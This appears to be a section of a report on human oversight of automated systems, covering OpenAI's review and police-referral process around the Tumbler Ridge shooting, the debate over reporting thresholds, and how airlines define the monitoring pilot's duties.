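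Also in 2024, Agostina Calabrese and colleagues timed professional moderators who saw explanations of why a post might be hateful. General explanations, which the moderators often ignored, did not speed up their decisions. Structured explanations, which tied parts of the post to parts of the policy, cut decision time by 7.4%, though faster decisions aren't necessarily better. Moderators seem more willing to use a recommendation if it refers to the rule they have to apply.

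The prevalence effect should make moderators miss more violations when violations are rare. When a category is vaguely defined, however, rarity can instead lead moderators to flag more harmless posts. In experiments that David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues published in 2018, people looking for threatening faces began to see neutral faces as threatening when real threats became scarce. People judging research proposals rejected more harmless ones when unethical ones became scarce. In a version with colored dots, the shift occurred even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist it. A moderator's idea of "hateful" can broaden in the same way when few hateful posts appear. Regular test posts with known answers might prevent this better than clear instructions, which may have little effect.

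None of these experiments followed moderators through a full shift to see whether they caught fewer violations toward the end. The experiments are better evidence about how moderators use advice and what they count as a violation than about how long they can keep reading carefully.

### From a flagged conversation to the police

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described how it reviewed violent conversations. A small team, trained on the company's usage policies, reviewed them and could ban accounts. If reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company could refer the case to law enforcement. It did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

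OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published that April, gives more of the steps:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag an account or conversation.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged messages and the surrounding conversation, and looks for patterns in the user's behavior over time.
3. The company dismisses the case, bans the user or escalates the case for a more detailed review.
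4. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, a further investigation assesses the risk with structured criteria. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases.
5. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

The reviewers have better tools than a person facing an approval prompt, since they can read what came before the flagged message. OpenAI limits their access to user data for privacy reasons but doesn't specify which data they can't see. Their authority to ban is reasonably clear. Neither document states who makes the final decision to call the police, or whether a reviewer can appeal a superior's decision not to.

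The documents also give no time limit, caseload or error rate for reviewers. Without these figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a reviewer reads the fiftieth violent conversation of the day as carefully as the first. Real threats are rare among many false ones, and reviewers get little feedback because OpenAI will seldom learn what happened to a user whose case it dismissed. Both conditions worry vigilance researchers. OpenAI could measure reviewers' vigilance by adding invented conversations to the queue and recording which ones they escalate.

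### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

Police say Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. She then killed five students and a staff member at a local school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), which draws on people familiar with the matter, gives the fullest account of what happened inside the company. Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to the chatbot. An automated system flagged the conversations, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some of them thought the messages pointed to possible real-world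 violence and urged leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, why the company had not told the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account before the shooting. Software had detected the account, she wrote, and human reviewers then considered both whether it broke the usage policy and whether to tell the police. From what the company could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

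After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the police had released her name. The company's system for catching banned users who came back had failed to catch her.

A ban appeals to reviewers who disagree about a user because it enforces the usage policy, costs the company little and avoids sending police to the home of someone who may be harmless. But it also prevents the reviewers from seeing later messages that might have settled their disagreement. A company that bans a user for alarming writing without telling anyone has to rely on its software to recognize her if she comes back.

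### Who decided, and what is before the courts

Families and survivors have sued OpenAI in Canada and the United States. The parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first claim in the British Columbia Supreme Court in March (Fortune, 2026). Seven more cases followed in the United States in April, and people who had been at the school filed another 30 complaints in a San Francisco federal court on September 2. The province of British Columbia sued in the same court on September 21. The courts have not yet ruled on what happened inside the company.

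The plaintiffs say the problem was who had the power to decide whether to tell the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes the September 2 complaints, which allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP. They also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", which lawyers write when they believe an allegation but cannot yet support it with direct knowledge.

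Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that Lehane had no part in the original decision and that the investigators do not report to Lehane. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that they set and apply the standards for telling the police. He also denied that public relations played any role. Claims Journal (2026) quotes the same denial alongside the plaintiffs' claim that the company accepted the risk of deaths to protect its brand.

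The accounts differ even on whether leaders vetoed a report. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of the Journal's reporting, the dozen employees debated making a report and decided against it themselves. According to the Journal's own article, employees urged leaders to make a report, and the leaders decided not to. The Journal's version is more reliable because it is the original, but it relies on unnamed sources and doesn't identify the leaders.

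British Columbia's lawsuit also alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders overruled the safety team. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the lawsuit bases that claim on the whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, so it adds less evidence than it might seem to. Altman has apologized to the town for not alerting the police, conceding that the company should have acted, but his apology doesn't establish who stopped it from doing so.

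The conversations are the most useful missing evidence, but OpenAI has refused to give them to the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Until a court or the company releases them, outsiders can't judge whether a careful reader in June 2025 should have seen a plan in them.

### Attention, authority or threshold

In the first account, there is no sign that anybody stopped paying attention. The software flagged the conversations, people read them, and some were worried enough to argue with their superiors. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, the operator was looking at the console.

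The second account is harder to assess. O'Leary describes a failure to recognize a returning user, which is a weakness in the software. She doesn't say whether the separate systems that look for violent content flagged anything Van Rootselaar wrote there. If they flagged nothing, reviewers had nothing to read, so attention would matter only if the systems flagged something and a tired reviewer dismissed it.

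OpenAI's strict threshold is the best-supported explanation for the decision not to call the police. OpenAI's statements show that the wording of the rule has since changed.

| Date | OpenAI's stated standard for telling the police |
|---|---|
| June 2025, as OpenAI later described it | A credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others |
| August 2025 | An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others; the company "may" refer it |
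| February 2026 | An imminent and credible risk, but the user need not have discussed the target, means and timing |
| April 2026 | The same flexible standard; the company notifies the police when a case meets it |

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria several months before her letter, with advice from mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts, and that under the new criteria it would refer the account it banned in June 2025. If she is right, the change in criteria would be enough to change the decision, even if reviewers read the conversations no more carefully than before. But OpenAI made this judgment after the shooting, when it had an incentive to present the problem as solved, and people who know the outcome tend to find earlier signs more alarming.

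The old standard also required evidence that reviewers were unlikely to have, since people can plan an attack without typing its date into a chatbot. The local police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, according to The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's reviewers, who could see the violent scenarios, presumably did not know about the police visits, and the police could not see the scenarios. Because the standard required OpenAI to establish imminence by itself, the two sets of evidence stayed separate.

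The police can also ask OpenAI for a user's data. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), the company may disclose the data without the usual legal process if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026. But an officer has to know or suspect that a relevant account exists before making a request.

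If the Journal's account is correct, the worried employees also lacked the authority to contact the RCMP themselves. With it, one of them might well have done so. But letting a single reviewer send the police to any user's door would create a different danger. For much the same reason, the EU's AI Act requires two people to verify a biometric match before anyone acts on it. OpenAI could instead let any two trained investigators make a referral, or require a leader who overrules them to record why. The Kentucky judges who had to give reasons still drifted back to their old habits, so a written reason would help mainly if someone outside the chain of command read it.

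If the leaders vetoed the recommendation because they honestly thought the evidence fell short, the looser threshold should change their decision next time. If they vetoed it to protect the company's image, as the plaintiffs allege, they could do so again under the new wording, because "credible" still leaves plenty of room for judgment. The outcome of the lawsuits therefore matters for how the reviewers' job is designed, as well as for the families.

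### The cost of a lower threshold

A lower threshold leads to more reports about harmless people. Suppose software flags 10,000 accounts for violent content, and ten of the users are planning an attack. A team with a strict threshold might report six of those ten, along with 1% of the harmless users, or about 100 people. If the same team lowered its threshold enough to catch nine of the ten, without getting better or worse at telling the two groups apart, it would also report about 1,000 harmless users. That is about 300 more false reports for each additional attacker found.

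These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse, but they show why the size of the error depends heavily on how rare attackers are. Judging three prevented shootings to be worth 900 unnecessary visits assumes that the police can investigate every report and that a visit does no harm. Van Rootselaar's case casts doubt on the first assumption, since officers already knew her and had once taken guns from the house. A report from OpenAI might have given them reason to do more, or they might have filed it without acting on it.

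OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. Many users would favor privacy. Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism that people were "incensed" when the company disclosed in August 2025 that it might report threats to the police. Six months later, much of the criticism was instead that the company reported too little. People confide in chatbots partly because they expect nobody else to read the conversation. If they think a dark passage in a story or an angry message after a breakup could lead to a police visit, some of those who most need to talk may stop.

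BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, who questions how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". Police normally need some legal basis for a search. A company that reads conversations and voluntarily reports the worst ones to police can bypass that requirement, even if each report is well meant.

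*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Altman agreed to apply the new standards to earlier cases and send any missed ones to the RCMP, according to Global News. Counting those cases, and how many of the users turned out to be dangerous, would show how many more referrals the looser threshold produces and how many of them are warranted. For a fair test, the reviewers would also need to not know which cases ended badly.

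### Who should set the threshold

OpenAI wrote the rule, applied it, later judged it too strict and wrote the replacement. An opinion article in The Tyee (2026), a British Columbia news site, calls the result "the same unaccountable architecture with a faster trigger". The article argues that Tumbler Ridge exposed a lack of governance more than a failure to report, and that a human in the loop is little comfort if the company alone decides what happens to that person's warning. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, similarly complains in Bond's article that the only people examining the safety systems are those who profit from them.

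David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called in February for a national threshold for reporting. According to Global News, Solomon wanted to know how reviewers make decisions and how OpenAI applies its escalation thresholds, and said the company's first promises lacked a detailed plan. OpenAI later agreed to consider how Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and policing could help assess flagged cases. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, warns that restricting access to chatbots would not settle what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behavior.

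US law already requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse once they know of it. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. The reviewer doesn't have to predict what the user will do next, and a specialist organization receives the report before the police do. Violent talk is much harder to define than an illegal image, so a law could not make reviewers' decisions about it this simple. But it could create a similar intermediary, with clinicians and threat assessors who can check a worrying conversation against other records before anyone sends an officer.

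A national rule would also have to be more specific than "imminent and credible". OpenAI's employees were using roughly that standard in June 2025, and a dozen people still disagreed about one account. Regulators could publish invented conversations with the correct decision for each, including a violent short story, a threat with no date, and a user who asks about guns after describing a grudge. Reviewers could practice on these, and regulators could use new ones to test whether two companies, or two reviewers on the same shift, make the same decision.

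## How airlines defined the job of the monitoring pilot

Airlines have settled many of the questions that OpenAI's reviewers had to argue about. A pilot monitoring a colleague's landing may know the exact altitude at which she must object, the words to use, and how many unanswered warnings to give before taking the controls.

An airliner normally has two pilots: a captain, who is in command, and a first officer. They usually take turns flying. The pilot who isn't flying talks to air traffic control, reads out checklists and watches for mistakes.

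### Errors that nobody challenged

The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the agency had faulted the crew. Of the 302 errors it lists, 70 were failures by one crew member to notice or challenge another's mistake. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents (84%). In 53 of these 70 cases, the NTSB considered the unchallenged mistake a cause of the accident.

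These figures don't show how often monitoring fails on ordinary flights, because crews who catch their mistakes rarely end up in an accident report. The NTSB also could not tell whether the monitoring pilot had missed the error or had noticed it and said nothing.

The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights, so most of the pilots who failed to speak up were first officers. Bad decisions made up 40% of the unchallenged errors but 22% of the original errors. Many of these decisions were failures to act, such as continuing a landing that the captain should have abandoned. The NTSB suggested that a first officer may worry about seeming to challenge the captain's authority. A failure to act may also give the first officer no obvious moment to speak.

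Even before 1994, the monitoring pilot's role was "well-defined" in most airlines' procedures, according to the NTSB. These procedures told pilots to cross-check instruments and answer each other's checklist items. Airlines also set fixed points during the descent at which a crew had to abandon the landing if the speed or descent rate was outside set limits. The NTSB's study is less clear about what a first officer was supposed to do when a captain continued past one of those points outside the limits.

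### From "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring"

Airlines used to call the second pilot the "pilot not flying". In the early 2000s, Robert Sumwalt, who later chaired the NTSB during its Uber investigation, and several colleagues urged the industry to take monitoring more seriously. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, then endorsed the title "pilot monitoring" in its guidance to airlines. FAA (2003) wrote that the old title "misses the point" because accidents and pilots' own experience showed how vital that pilot was as a monitor.

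Many airlines adopted the title and added at least some monitoring duties to their manuals. The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014), written by a group from airlines, pilots' unions, manufacturers and government, concluded that these changes had not been enough. The group also disliked the new title because it could imply that the pilot flying doesn't need to monitor. It considered alternatives such as "pilot A" and "pilot B" but found nothing better.

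The group improved the job description. One major airline had told its monitoring pilots that their main responsibility was to ensure that the other pilot flew safely and followed the rules. The group pointed out that this didn't mention the aircraft's flight path. Its own version makes watching the flight path and immediately raising any concern the main duties, with radio calls and other tasks second.

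The 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 near Buffalo, New York, had shown that general reminders to monitor could achieve little. The crew failed to recognize that the aircraft had lost 50 knots of airspeed in 22 seconds. The aircraft stalled and crashed into a house, killing 50 people. Colgan mentioned the importance of monitoring in its guidance, and its instructors discussed and evaluated it in the simulator, but the airline gave pilots no specific training in how to do it. In November 2013 the FAA issued a rule that required such training and required pilots to follow their airline's monitoring procedures. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply.

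### What to watch, and when to drop other work

The FAA's current guidance, *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), recommends that one pilot always fly while the other monitors, and that they swap roles only when one says so and the other accepts aloud. The guidance is advisory, and it notes that airline manuals still don't always define the two roles clearly. A similar rule for handing over control would have settled who was responsible for Tesla's cars in Austin once a teleoperator had taken over.

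The Flight Safety Foundation's guide adds a schedule that divides a flight into parts according to how likely the aircraft is to stray from its path and how serious that would be.

| Risk | When | How closely to watch | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Level cruise above 10,000 feet; parked with the brake set | Normal | Meals, paperwork and planning, as long as one pilot keeps watching |
| Medium | Most climbs and descents; ordinary taxiing | More often | Short, essential tasks, done by the monitoring pilot |
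| High | Close to the ground; within 1,000 feet of a new altitude; turning or changing speed; crossing a runway | Constantly | None, unless urgent and unavoidable |

The guide tells pilots to check each instrument as often as they would if they were flying by hand at that moment. It gives no figure, but trained pilots already know the standard from experience. A pilot who has to look away tells the other, for example by saying "I'm heads down", and the other then watches more closely.

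Airlines also have to make sure that their own rules don't interfere with monitoring. One airline required an announcement to passengers as the aircraft passed 10,000 feet, when air traffic control was likely to issue new instructions. The airline dropped the requirement after noticing that it distracted one of the pilots at that point. Uber, by contrast, added a task for its lone operators by giving them a tablet to fill in.

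### An unstable approach, step by step

An approach is unstable if the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise not ready to land. The usual remedy is a go-around, in which the pilots abandon the landing, climb and try again. The FAA advises airlines to specify which deviations matter, what the monitoring pilot must say about them and when she should take over, but it lets each airline set the numerical limits.

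Suppose air traffic control has kept an aircraft high and fast until late in its descent. The example below combines one airline's altitude limits with the FAA's suggested steps for taking control.

1. At 1,500 feet, five miles from the runway, the monitoring pilot sees that the speed is too high and says "20 knots fast". The flying pilot answers "correcting" and slows down. They may continue.
2. At 1,000 feet, she checks that the landing gear and flaps are in position. If they aren't, the crew can still fix the problem on the way down.
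3. At 500 feet, the aircraft is still too fast. She calls "unstable", and the flying pilot must go around.
4. If he neither answers nor corrects the problem, she challenges him again.
5. If he ignores the second challenge, she says "I have control, going around" and becomes the flying pilot.

The call at 500 feet addresses the difficulty the NTSB found in 1994. Failing to go around is an omission, so the monitoring pilot has no action to object to. A fixed altitude gives her a definite moment to speak. She also doesn't have to accuse the captain of bad judgment, because she is only reading out a number and a word that the airline chose. The steps have to happen quickly, because at a typical descent rate of 700 feet a minute, an aircraft at 500 feet is about 43 seconds from the ground.

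### What an observer saw in 60 cockpits

Between 2005 and 2008, after the change of title, the airline pilot Ben Berman sat behind the crew on 60 ordinary flights at three large airlines and noted every departure from written procedure, however small. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports 899 deviations (15 per flight), 391 of them in monitoring. Crews caught and corrected only 18% of all deviations and 6% of those in monitoring.

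Most deviations were harmless, and pilots had so many chances to deviate that they probably did so less than 1% of the time. But Dismukes and Berman estimate that about a third of the time, crews omitted the required "1,000 feet to go" call, or made it late, as the aircraft neared its assigned altitude.

That result is striking because the duty specifies an exact altitude and exact words. The pilot has a few seconds to make the call, often while doing something else, and a reliable chime sounds at the same altitude. Many pilots spoke only after they heard it. The researchers suspect automation complacency and doubt that telling pilots to try harder would change much. The call is meant to protect the crew when someone has set the automation wrongly, and in that case the chime may not sound.

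Eleven of the 60 approaches were unstable at some point. Two crews corrected the problem before the last altitude limit, which was 1,000 or 500 feet depending on the airline. One crew went around, as the rules required, and the other eight landed. All eight aircraft were stable before touchdown, though one became stable only at 200 feet and landed too far along the runway.

Monitoring pilots on these approaches left out required callouts. Dismukes and Berman suggest some may have assumed the flying pilot already knew, or not wanted to distract him when he was busy. None of the monitoring pilots said how far off the approach was, as in "20 knots fast", but their airlines didn't require that. The researchers recommend that airlines consider requiring it, partly because a first officer can more easily give a captain a number than a criticism.

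The altitude limit may also have been too strict. Five of the eight aircraft were stable by 500 feet, and the researchers ask whether a limit of 1,000 feet is realistic. If pilots often break a rule without consequences, they may stop taking it seriously, even when the runway is short. The same may happen if an airline demands strict compliance but also presses crews to save fuel and arrive on time.

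The study relied on only one observer, who knew some aircraft better than others, and the crews knew he was watching. He had no comparable observations from before the change of title, so we can't tell from the results whether monitoring had improved, but they do show that it still had many gaps after several years of official attention.

### Rules, training, alarms and rank

The best evidence that specific callouts help comes from efforts to stop aircraft from overshooting their assigned altitudes. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Altitude Deviations* reports that altitude-awareness programs at several airlines significantly reduced these errors, but it gives no figures. The programs also stress monitoring in general, so the callouts may not be the only cause of the reduction.

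Larger datasets can't isolate the effect of rules either. The Flight Safety Foundation analyzed ratings by cockpit observers on more than 15,000 flights. Crews whose monitoring before takeoff was rated "poor" averaged 2.1 mismanaged errors, compared with 0.7 for those rated "good". According to the guide, fatigue or overload could cause both poor monitoring and more errors. The same observers rated the monitoring and recorded the errors, so seeing many errors may have led them to rate the monitoring lower. No published study seems to compare monitoring before and after airlines adopted detailed callouts, or before and after the 2019 training deadline.

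Captains and first officers work from the same procedures, but captains caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations when they were monitoring, while first officers caught 12.1%. The wording of the role is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. First officers may have noticed fewer deviations, but simulator studies suggest that rank also matters. In those studies, captains who saw an error tended to give commands, while first officers tended to hint. The most common reason that pilots of either rank gave for staying silent was that the error seemed too minor to mention.

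Airlines have tried to change this through crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and share work. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, examined accidents at major airlines from 1983 to 1995 and found that pilots had not correctly used the principles of this training in at least a third of the accidents they had partly caused. Familiarity between crew members may also help. In Dismukes and Berman's study, crews on their first day together made 18.6 deviations per flight, compared with 13.9 for other crews.

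Better rules and more confident first officers only help if somebody notices the fault. In a 2007 simulator study, Nadine Sarter and colleagues tracked the eyes of experienced pilots and made a display show the wrong autopilot mode during a climb. A third of the pilots never looked directly at it, and none reported the error, although the researchers had told them to report anything unusual. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, many pilots understand the autopilot's modes poorly, so better technical training might have helped more than a stricter order to report.

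### How far AI companies could copy this

A monitoring pilot watches another pilot, who can explain his plans. The Flight Safety Foundation encourages the flying pilot to announce when he intends to descend and to ask the monitoring pilot to remind him if he seems likely to miss that point. When she objects and he answers "correcting", she knows he has seen the problem. The drivers who hit obstacles on Victor and colleagues' test track got no such confirmation from their cars. Uber went back to putting two operators in each car, but neither could ask the software what it was about to do.

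Pilots can also check speed, altitude and descent rate against correct ranges, so two pilots can agree that an approach is unstable even if they disagree about how dangerous it is. A robotaxi company could set similar limits for speed and distance from an obstacle. OpenAI's reviewers have no instrument that shows how close a user is to violence, so they would have to rely on worked examples.

The monitoring pilot's other work can distract her, but it also breaks up the watching, and the riskiest parts of a flight are fairly short. Monitoring a long cruise, which the Flight Safety Foundation compares to watching paint dry, is the part of her job most like the work of many AI monitors. The guide lets the two pilots take turns eating, talking and doing paperwork instead of both staring at the instruments for hours. It can allow this because at 35,000 feet they usually have time to correct a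 mistake, while a safety driver on a city street may have two seconds.
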